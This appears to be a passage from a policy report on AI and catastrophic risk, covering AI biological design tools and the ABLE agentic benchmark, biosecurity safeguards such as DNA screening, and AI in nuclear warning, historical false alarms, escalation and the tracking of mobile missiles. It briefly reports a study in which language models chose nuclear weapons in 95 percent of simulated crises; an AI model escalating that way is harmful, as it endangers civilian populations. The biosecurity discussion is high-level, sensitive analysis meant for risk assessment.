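SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, has since tested how well language models can operate design tools. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a protein-design project that could be used for medicine or for harm. They split the project into one planning task and eight practical ones, which ranged from finding published information to running a specialised program and judging its results. Each model attempted each task ten times, and the team scored every attempt from 0 to 1. The team kept the project's subject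 and the scoring method secret so that the benchmark would not help anyone do harm.

Seven of the models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, refused every task. For comparison, 11 human experts attempted three of the tasks without AI.

| Task | Two best models overall | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the project | 0.88 and 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Using a design program | 0.86 and 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Choosing the best designs | 0.90 and 0.92 | 0.70 |

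The large gap in planning may exaggerate the models' advantage. The score measures how complete a plan is, and a language model can write a long, detailed plan in minutes, while the experts had one hour. The gap in choosing designs is less likely to exaggerate the advantage, because that task had a fixed set of best answers.

The same two models scored only 0.20 and 0.30 on devising a design strategy. Only one model earned a perfect score at least once on each of the eight practical tasks. Multiplying its success rates, as Cai and colleagues suggest, gives it an estimated chance of about 3 percent of completing the whole project. A skilled user could improve on that by correcting the model's mistakes, but would also need the model less.

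All 15 models date from 2025, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. The benchmark also can't show whether the seven models that refused would have scored higher than the rest.

Chan and colleagues cite work in which Claude, a general-purpose model, designed new proteins by itself, and the proteins worked in laboratory tests. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a language model built for biology and drug discovery, with a plugin that connects it to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). NTI is a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The Frontier Model Forum is the leading AI companies' own safety body. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) concentrates on tools that contribute materially to biological design, "especially when used in agentic settings",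 where a language model plans and carries out the work.

NTI reports that specialised models still beat large general biological models at particular tasks, such as predicting how active a gene will be. Sandbrink's distinction is still useful for separating two kinds of harm, but it no longer matches a division between types of software, because a language model that operates a design tool could widen access to whatever the tool can do.

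### How many tools raise concern

The field is large and growing quickly. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a separate database of 1,196 models. The totals are close, but the two groups searched differently and may not have counted the same things.

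Most of these tools are of little use to an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum sets aside many that only classify, interpret or check data. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 57 of the most advanced tools. They rated 13 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing a closer look), according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

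The 13 tools rated Red are about 23 percent of the 57 assessed, but that share does not apply to the whole field because the assessors selected the most capable tools. A Red rating is a judgement about what a tool could contribute to misuse, and does not mean that anyone has misused it.

Eight of the 13 Red tools are fully open source, so anyone can download and run them. Chan and colleagues report that the assessors found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, so developers had not generally been holding back their riskier tools. Many developers are academics who routinely publish their code so that others can check and build on it.

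The 57 ratings describe the field at one moment, and new tools appear constantly, so RAND is building an observatory that will search for new tools, assess them and warn governments about the most worrying ones. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools before releasing them.

### The laboratory bottleneck

The risk may be limited, mainly because skilled people would still have to make the designed substance, show that it works, produce enough of it and deliver it. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which experienced laboratory workers have not written down or cannot easily put into words.

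Past programmes failed at these stages even when they had trained scientists. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to produce biological weapons in the 1990s, although its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. Sandbrink notes that the Soviet and Iraqi programmes struggled to coordinate large teams in secret, even with the resources of a state.

The predictions also often fail. In one experiment, researchers used genome models to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and Chan and colleagues report that 16 produced viable viruses. Success is much more common with simpler designs. Another team generated short proteins meant to kill bacteria, and 97 percent of them showed some activity in the laboratory.

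A dangerous new pathogen would be much closer to the difficult end of that range because it would need several properties at once, including the ability to reproduce in people, spread between them and make them seriously ill. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, found that AI models had only a limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. NTI found in spring 2026 that biological models still performed poorly on cases unlike their training data, including the effects of mutations in viruses. Teran, in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, also lists data quality and the complexity of biology among the main constraints. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and an experiment confirmed that it worked.

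A legitimate laboratory can tolerate a high failure rate by making hundreds of designs and keeping the few that work. A group working in secret would have less money and fewer staff, and each round of testing would add to the risk of having an accident or being caught.

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, access to language models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether 153 novices could complete a set of laboratory tasks, though the trial tested general-purpose models rather than design tools. But Chan and colleagues cite a second 2026 study in which novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

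The bottleneck therefore protects best against people with no training. It is much less of an obstacle to a government laboratory or an insider who already has the equipment, and Sandbrink expected design tools to matter most for these users. Chan and colleagues think well-resourced groups may gain relatively little from AI because they can already do so much, but that even a modest gain for them could have serious effects.

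### Whether automation will remove the bottleneck

The reply to the laboratory argument is that machines are beginning to do laboratory work too. In a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed 36,000 experiments. Ginkgo's automated laboratory carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results of each round to plan the next. Customers can already send work to "cloud laboratories" of this kind over the internet.

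Experts told NTI that such laboratories can automate particular procedures but cannot switch between the many jobs that a human researcher does. The 36,000 experiments were variations on one kind of task, making proteins more cheaply. A laboratory that could turn an arbitrary design into a working organism would have to do much more.

NTI nevertheless expects that within two to five years some systems will continuously design molecules, test them and retrain themselves on the results. It says these systems might remove the need for laboratory expertise. If that happened, the failure rates would matter less, because a system could run more attempts and learn from the failures.

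Chemists face a similar change. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, asked a group of scientists to study it. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that automated laboratories are still mostly in advanced research centres but are becoming easier to buy and operate remotely. As these laboratories depend less on human expertise, the traditional signs of a weapons programme could change, and inspectors might not recognise one.

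Better language models could ease the bottleneck even without robots. Sandbrink, who divided tacit knowledge into several kinds, thought AI would do little for physical dexterity but could supply the small adjustments that scientists know about and rarely publish, and could combine knowledge from several specialities. The 2026 trial is evidence against a large effect from the models of mid-2025, but those models are now well over a year old. Chan and colleagues note that some researchers also argue such trials understate the risk, because tacit knowledge was never as big a barrier as people supposed.

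How much automation helps an attacker will depend partly on who owns the machines. A company that runs a cloud laboratory can see what its customers order and refuse the work, but it has no such control over a private laboratory. This safeguard would weaken if the equipment became cheap enough for small groups to buy.

### Safeguards and how much they cover

A chatbot can refuse a request because the request is written in words. Protein and genome models mostly work on sequences, which don't state what the user intends, so Chan and colleagues conclude that most of the protection has to come from outside the model.

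One approach is to withhold some training data so that a model never becomes good at the most dangerous tasks. The makers of a leading genome model, for example, left out viruses known to infect humans. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a plan to govern certain biological data as strictly as health records, according to OODA Loop's *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. The plan could work only for data that are not yet public, since nobody can take back what is already online. It could also hinder vaccine researchers, who often need the same data that would teach a model about dangerous viruses.

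Managed access limits who can use a model without reducing its abilities. The developer keeps the model on its own computers, checks that users have a legitimate purpose, and gives more powerful functions only to those who need them. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind this way to approved organisations, and NTI reports that a growing number of companies sell design services through websites while keeping the models private. Companies seem to do this largely to protect commercial secrets, so access may be tightest for the most profitable models rather than the most dangerous ones.

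Only 3 percent of biological design tools had safety measures in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. Managed access cannot cover a model that its developer has already published, because the developer no longer controls the copies. The OPCW report recommends that the organisation keep a list of companies that sell chemistry software and make them aware of the risks, with special attention to products that anyone can use without an identity check.

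Some scientists worry that controls will do more harm than good. *Virologist Opinions*, a study based on interviews with virologists, warns that badly designed rules could limit the benefits of AI without meaningfully reducing the danger. This objection is strongest against rules that treat every biological model alike, because few of these models raise serious concern.

Screening of DNA orders works at a later stage. Researchers who want to turn a genetic design into a physical substance usually buy the DNA from a specialist company, and many of these companies compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening does not depend on which model produced the design, so it gives some protection even against misuse of open-source tools. However, synthetic DNA is much harder to control than fissile material because it is an everyday laboratory supply.

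Screening coverage depends on whether DNA suppliers choose to screen. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes screening as uneven across the industry and calls for a standard system. A 2023 US executive order required federally funded researchers to use screened DNA and, as Peppin et al. (2025) note, set a lower computing threshold for biological models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require DNA suppliers to screen orders and verify their customers. When NTI reviewed the bill that spring, it was unclear whether Congress would pass it.

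Researchers have found weaknesses in all these safeguards, so most specialists recommend using several together. Screening, at least, can be improved. After one team privately reported a problem, suppliers of screening software revised their products, and Chan and colleagues say detection became substantially better.

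## AI in nuclear warning and launch decisions

Nuclear weapons, unlike AI-designed pathogens, already exist. Nine countries have them, and crews can launch some of them within minutes of an order. AI could therefore contribute to a nuclear war without controlling any weapons, either by wrongly indicating that an attack had begun or by leaving people too little time to check.

### From sensor to launch order

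Nuclear states organise their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) differently and keep most of the details secret, but a warning follows roughly the same path in each. Sensors detect a launch, officers assess whether it is an attack, advisers brief the leader, the leader decides, and crews carry out any order.

The American warning and launch process is the best documented. Satellites that detect the heat of a missile's exhaust usually give the earliest warning. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a study of declassified documents, the satellites that the United States introduced around 1970 gave 25 to 30 minutes' notice of an attack. Early-warning radars, which detect missiles later in flight, gave about 15 minutes. A missile launched from a submarine near the American coast left three to seven minutes.

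Officers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, compare sensor readings and judge whether a launch is a threat. If it might be, they hold a conference call with the Pentagon and the White House. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, described one such call in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). Two missiles had taken off from the Kuril Islands, which was not unusual, but the area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom joined within a minute, and the call ended after five minutes, once officers had established that both missiles would land in the Soviet Far East.

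Only the president can order an American launch. Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, wrote that a president would have had three to seven minutes to decide on retaliation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window at 15 to 30 minutes, but that includes time to verify the attack.

Much of this time pressure comes from policy. The United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them, a practice usually called launch on warning. Outside experts describe Russia's posture the same way, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The United States says China may be moving towards launch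 on warning too. A government confident that its submarines would survive could wait to see whether anything exploded, so a false alarm would be much less dangerous.

Neighbouring countries have far less time. In the May 2025 conflict, India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. That is too short for a useful conference call, and Su and colleagues see a strong incentive for Pakistan to automate more of its response.

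| Step | Automation that already exists | AI in development or under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect a launch | Software detects and tracks objects | Learned models that separate missiles from false tracks |
| Officers assess it | Computers combine and display the tracks | Models that link satellite, radar and intelligence data |
| Advisers brief the leader | Communications links and prepared attack plans | Software that recommends options |
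| The leader decides | None publicly known | None publicly known |
| Crews carry out the order | Electronic transmission of orders; in the Soviet Perimeter system, automatic transfer of launch authority | Models that adjust targets and flight paths |

### What nuclear states are adopting in 2026

Most of the public evidence is American. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing US warning systems as semi-automated, with people interpreting what the software detects. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning model for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to predict whether it is a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

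A larger Pentagon project, JADC2, could bring AI closer to nuclear command. The project is building a network to connect sensors and commanders across all US forces, and AI is central to how the network will interpret information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that one of the project's five official priorities is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

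Specialists disagree about how far militaries have adopted AI in nuclear operations. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although the Pentagon was still making progress on uses such as protecting nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from cyberattack. In August, the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) asserted that nuclear states were "rapidly integrating" AI into their nuclear operations. The association's July factsheet had said only that militaries were potentially doing so.

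The disagreement over whether AI is already used in nuclear systems is partly about what counts as a nuclear use of AI. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September, Isabelle Williams includes intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, because they influence how leaders interpret a warning. By that standard, AI already has nuclear uses, but there is no public evidence that any state has given a learned model authority to launch.

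Less is known about other countries. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military sent to suppliers, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is only modestly reassuring, because a government would be unlikely to advertise its most secret work. Su and colleagues report that several nuclear states have explored AI for early warning. However, they found no direct link between AI and the new warning networks in China and India.

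### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces, and at the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports that six minutes passed before satellite data failed to confirm any incoming missiles.

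The rule-based computers had displayed a simulated attack. Press reports blamed a staff member for loading a training tape by mistake, and many accounts still do. According to the National Security Archive, software for testing the computers had sent its simulation to the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

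On 3 June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip caused NORAD to send other command posts false warnings of a missile attack. NORAD regularly sent these posts a message giving the number of missiles detected, normally 000. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so the messages reported 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Commanders called off the alert because the satellites and radars, which were working properly, showed nothing unusual.

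Three days later the same error returned while NORAD was running the computers to find its cause. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews started their engines again, but this time officers resolved the matter without a threat assessment conference. Defence secretary Harold Brown told Carter that engineers could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests.

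The most famous story from this period is hard to date. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Arms Control Association director Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes another false alarm, about a missile from a submarine off Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski that it had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

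In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The system, which was rule-based and partly automated, had misinterpreted sensor data of unusual sunlight on clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the system was relatively untested. He treated the warning as a false alarm and did not report an attack.

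Messmer (2025) writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that Petrov saved the world. That may be true, but it can't be proved, because his superiors and the Soviet leadership would still have had to believe the warning and order a launch. But they would have had only minutes to consider it, in one of the tensest years of the Cold War.

The American officers could compare the alarm with separate sensors. Petrov relied on his understanding of how a nuclear war would probably begin, which the warning system could not measure. Brown assured Carter that such "human safeguards" would always prevent an irreversible mistake. Sagan, whose study of nuclear close calls supported Perrow's theory of normal accidents, was less confident. He argued that if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse.

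### Why most alarms would be false

Real threats are far rarer in nuclear warning than they were for Patriot in 2003, so even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, that the system detects 99 percent of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days. The probability that an alarm is real is then

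P = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.01

Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, there would be one attack on average and about 100 false alarms, so about 1 percent of alarms would be real. Different assumptions would give very different results.

| Assumptions | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1% |
| System detects every attack | 1% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 9% |
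| Two independent systems must both raise an alarm that day | 91% |
| The same two systems, with 10% of false alarms from a shared cause | 9% |
| Original system in a crisis, with a 1 in 100 chance of attack that day | 91% |

Independent confirmation makes an alarm far more believable, while detecting a larger share of attacks hardly does. Common-cause failures can undo the benefit of confirmation, as they do with backups, so software that merges satellite and radar data into one assessment calls for caution. If officers see only the merged result, they may mistake a fault in the model for agreement between two sensors. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned that combining sources in this way "may create false confidence" among leaders.

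An attack would be more likely in a crisis, so officers would be right to take the same alarm far more seriously. But about one alarm in eleven would still be false, and a crisis is when a mistake would be most likely to start a war.

### Training and testing without a nuclear war

A model can learn to recognise missile launches from real examples, because satellites have recorded many tests and space launches. There are no such recordings of a nuclear missile attack, and there have been few nuclear crises. Messmer expects a model trained on other kinds of crisis to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one, because each crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved.

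Engineers can simulate attacks, but a simulation contains only the situations its designers think of. In 1960, a new American radar in Greenland detected echoes from the moon, and the warning system reported a missile attack. Designers who had not anticipated the moon, or sunlight on high clouds, would not have included either in the training data. Distribution shift is therefore especially hard to avoid in nuclear warning.

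To be 95 percent confident that a warning system raises a false alarm less than once in 10,000 days, engineers would need to test it for about 30,000 days (82 years) without one. They could test it faster on archived recordings, but those come almost entirely from peacetime. A major software update would also make earlier results less relevant.

Su and colleagues say the shortage of data pushes developers towards language models. In a King's College London study cited by AI Frontiers, however, such models chose nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. This result is evidence about general-purpose models, not about specialised warning software.

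### How AI could reduce errors

Software might have caught several of the historical faults. Agahi suggests that AI could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and look for unusual sensor readings that indicate broken equipment. In June 1980, a program that checked NORAD's messages against the raw sensor data could have exposed the faulty chip within seconds, even without a learned model.

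Faster analysis could also leave leaders more time to decide. Messmer thinks this could greatly reduce the risk of unintended escalation if they use the time to ask questions. They might instead come to expect quicker answers, as American commanders did with target selection in Iran.

A tenth as many false alarms would be a real improvement. In the illustrative example, one would occur about every 27 years instead of every three. But an officer could then spend a career without seeing a false alarm, so automation bias could cancel some of the benefit.

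Designers also have to weigh false alarms against missed attacks. Su and colleagues note that governments fear missing a fast or stealthy strike, and that this fear could lead them to automate. If engineers made the system more sensitive in response, it would probably raise more false alarms.

Agahi separates detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a genuine threat, a judgment that depends on politics as well as physics. Petrov was making that judgment when he reasoned about the five missiles. The case for AI is therefore strongest when it is used as an additional check on sensors and communications and officers can still see the original data. The case is much weaker for using AI to advise a leader on what the enemy intends.

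### Six routes to escalation

AI could contribute to a nuclear war in ways other than raising a false alarm. Maas and colleagues distinguish intentional escalation, in which a government knowingly acts to gain an advantage, from several unintentional kinds. A leader might act on wrong information, a third party might provoke two nuclear states into fighting, or human and machine failures might combine to cause a launch without any properly informed decision. Maas and colleagues describe six uses or effects of AI that could start one of these processes.

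The most direct risk is automated decision-making within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where software might authorise a launch or choose targets without supervision. Few states appeared interested in this, and usable training images of targets such as mobile launchers were scarce. AI could also put people under more pressure by speeding up a conflict. A government that overestimates its enemy's AI could rush its own decisions, even if the systems it fears don't exist.

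AI might also do harm from outside the nuclear system. An AI failure in an electricity grid or an intelligence database could disrupt NC3 even if nuclear commanders had refused to use AI. AI-generated disinformation could confuse leaders during a crisis, and a third party might spread it deliberately. Attackers could also use AI to break into NC3. Some military networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so the victim of a cyberattack on conventional forces might mistake it for preparation for a nuclear strike.

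The sixth route is the effect of military AI on the wider nuclear balance. For example, AI could help one state track another's missile submarines. A state that feared losing its ability to retaliate might be tempted to strike early, or to adopt AI before it was safe.

A 2026 case gives some support to the concern about peripheral systems. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report that the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran, after an analyst using AI wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when somebody found the error. One anonymous source told CNN that the incident "almost started a war", but CNN did not establish how the analyst had used AI. Although the error did not involve missile warning or launch, it brought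 the forces of two nuclear powers close to a confrontation.

### Perimeter and automated threats

The Soviet Union went further towards automating nuclear retaliation than any other state is known to have. In the 1980s it developed a rule-based system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", because its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could give an order. Commanders would switch the system on in a crisis. If it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in silos.

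Perimeter could have made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who were sure that their forces would retaliate had less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. But it also relied heavily on a few officers who would have had almost no outside information. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy about combining so few people with so much automation. The National Security Archive says that Perimeter may have remained operational into the early 1990s, and that only Russian records could show how it has changed since.

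Some American commentators have called for a similar system, while senior US defence officials have insisted on keeping a person in the decision chain. Both sides were thinking mainly about retaliation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) ask whether a government could use automation to support aggression.

A threat to attack another nuclear state first is usually hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite a devastating response. Automation could make the threat more credible by removing the leader's opportunity to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in a survey experiment with members of the British parliament and the British public. In their scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including Britain, that came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated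 it, and they were more willing to back down.

This shows why a government might be tempted, but survey answers are a limited guide to what leaders would do in a crisis. The researchers told respondents about the automation, but a real government would have to convince its enemy that the system existed and that nobody could switch it off. It would also have good reasons to keep a secret way to do so. If it did give up control, a single false detection could start the war it had hoped to avoid.

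### Whether leaders would give up the decision

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to AI. Developers have no data from a nuclear war, and enemies could try to manipulate the system's inputs. Leaders also want to keep control of the most important decision they could face, and authoritarian rulers want this even more because they tend to distrust anyone else with power. Armed forces also have little practical need for AI in launching nuclear weapons, since they choose most of the targets in advance. AI is far more useful for finding mobile targets in a conventional war.

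Christopher Ford, a former US State Department official, takes a similar view in the New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*. He calls the American and Chinese presidents' 2024 statement on human control "low-hanging fruit", because it ruled out something neither was likely to do.

The political argument is persuasive in ordinary circumstances. Perimeter is the main evidence against it. An authoritarian government that feared its leaders would be killed did arrange to transfer launch authority automatically, although it kept people in the bunker. A state that lost confidence in its submarines or its communications might face the same pressure.

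AI Frontiers sees more danger in how AI affects the people who make the decisions. AI could push them into an arms race. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, but AI Frontiers doubts that leaders would tolerate a comparable gap in AI, because many believe the winner could gain a permanent advantage. Leaders could also miscalculate, because nobody can reliably compare two armies' software. Missiles are easier to compare because inspectors can count them, but Americans still greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles in the 1950s.

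AI could also shorten the time available for a launch decision. AI Frontiers says that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which use AI to help them navigate, could reduce it to less than ten minutes. This probably overstates the change for countries with infrared satellites, which should still detect the launch. But those countries might learn the weapon's target much later, and most nuclear states have weaker warning systems.

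### What "human in the loop" leaves open

Almost everyone in this debate wants to keep a "human in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* uses a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a person must select and authorise each target. If the person is only "on the loop", the machine can act by itself unless the person stops it.

These definitions come from the debate over conventional autonomous weapons, and they fit nuclear decisions poorly. A president could personally authorise every target while relying entirely on software to determine whether an attack was under way. The 2024 American and Chinese statement covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons", so it would permit this. Su and colleagues find that states have not clearly defined which steps before the decision must also remain under human control.

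Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, calls the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) the most serious long-term risk from military AI. Williams argues that giving leaders the formal right to decide might not reduce this risk much, because it is unclear how much control they have if they depend on AI-generated assessments or have so little time that they need AI to keep up. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now studies crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that careless analysts existed long before AI, but she thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the information came from.

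Petrov and an officer with only one screen and 30 seconds to decide would both count as humans in the loop. Petrov could disagree with the computer because he knew its weaknesses and had his own idea of what an attack would look like, but his superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol. A stricter rule could require that officers see at least one source the AI has not processed, that they practise with false alarms, and that nobody punish them for doubting the system.

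Williams proposes that each nuclear state carry out regular independent reviews of how its weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority, and that these reviews now cover AI. They could examine supporting systems that a promise about launch decisions does not cover. But governments would have to show reviewers some of their most closely guarded secrets, and other countries would have little way of knowing how thorough the reviews were.

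## AI that makes hidden nuclear forces easier to find

A narrow AI system could also raise the risk of nuclear war without malfunctioning or attacking anything. Satellites can easily photograph missile silos, so states protect their second-strike capability by also putting missiles on submarines or, in countries such as Russia and China, on large trucks that move between hiding places. Software that combined satellite images, sonar recordings and intercepted signals well enough to find those submarines and trucks could make a first strike look possible.

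A counterforce strike is an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. If it destroyed every weapon, the victim could not retaliate.

### How better detection could lead to war

If a country becomes better at finding its rival's mobile missiles, the rival might scatter them more widely, build more or prepare to launch them sooner, for fear of losing them in a surprise attack. The first country could mistake these precautions for preparations to attack and raise its own alert level. A false warning would then be more likely to end in a launch, because both governments would have less time to check it and more reason to believe it.

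Some of these responses, such as decoys and quieter submarines, protect a force without bringing it closer to launch. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed riskier ones in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published in March 2026. Crews might drive their launchers faster, which makes accidents more likely. Governments might communicate less with their forces for fear of interception, or let lower-ranking officers order a launch in case an enemy disabled the command network.

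Russia may already have responded in this way. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND study, reports that Russia once expected mobile missiles to keep its arsenal safe and planned to scrap its large silo-based ones. It then began to worry that the United States could threaten the mobile missiles, and invested in Sarmat, a new silo-based missile. Silos would probably not survive an attack, so Geist and Lohn infer that Russia intends to launch while an attack is still under way.

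AI was only one of Russia's worries. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, says Russia and China have expanded and diversified their forces to make sure they can retaliate as American precision weapons and missile defences improve. Both still seem to consider themselves vulnerable. This supports the link between fear and larger arsenals, but it doesn't show that AI caused the fear.

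### Why belief in the capability may be enough

Geist and Lohn based their study on three workshops in 2017, at which nuclear specialists and AI researchers discussed how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. The participants fell into three camps. "Complacents" thought that finding a rival's launchers would remain too difficult even for advanced AI. "Alarmists" thought AI could upset the nuclear balance even if it only seemed effective. "Subversionists" expected countries to find ways of fooling the AI, which might restore a defender's confidence or lead an attacker to think it could evade detection.

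At one workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target a rival's forces. A group that included a prominent AI researcher disagreed, because an enemy can deceive most learned models.

A government cannot inspect its rival's software, so it must assume the software might work. Geist and Lohn therefore worried about AI that works "just well enough to feed uncertainty". They report that the workshop participants expected the greatest danger immediately after a new capability appeared, before anyone understood its limits.

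A system designed for use against one country can also frighten others. The United States has wanted the ability to track the mobile missiles of a minor nuclear power, and Geist and Lohn say that Russia and China fear the same technology could eventually threaten their own forces. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warned that efforts to find such missiles were making the United States and others better able to attack nuclear deterrents. American officials would find it hard to prove that software trained to recognise North Korean missile trucks could not be retrained to recognise Chinese ones.

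### The chance of destroying every launcher

Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is

P = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

On average one launcher survives (20 × 0.05), and there is a 64 percent chance that at least one does.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 20 | Average survivors of 20 | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average survivors of 100 |
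|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 2 | 0.003% | 10 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.02 | 90% | 0.1 |

The chance of destroying a launcher depends on every step of the attack. If the attacker has a 97 percent chance of finding a launcher, a 99 percent chance of tracking it until a weapon arrives and a 99 percent chance of then destroying it, the combined chance is about 95 percent. Better recognition software helps mainly with finding and tracking.

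By the same calculation, the attacker would have a 77 percent chance of destroying every launcher in a force of five. Small arsenals are therefore the most exposed, which is why a frightened government might build more launchers.

In practice the outcomes would not be independent, because one type of decoy or one software fault might mislead the attacker about many launchers at once. In the extreme case, where all 20 launchers survive or none do, the chance of complete success rises to 95 percent, but in the other 5 percent of cases the attacker faces retaliation from all 20. The average number of survivors is still one. Shared errors would make an attack look more promising but make its failure far worse. No government could rehearse the attack to find out how its errors were related.

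Strategists disagree about whether one or two surviving launchers would be enough to deter an attack. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's defence research institute NIDS, describes an "optimistic" view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. Winter-Levy contrasts this view with "damage limitation", long US government policy, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If so, AI that found most of a rival's weapons would matter even if it never found the rest.

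### Mobile missiles

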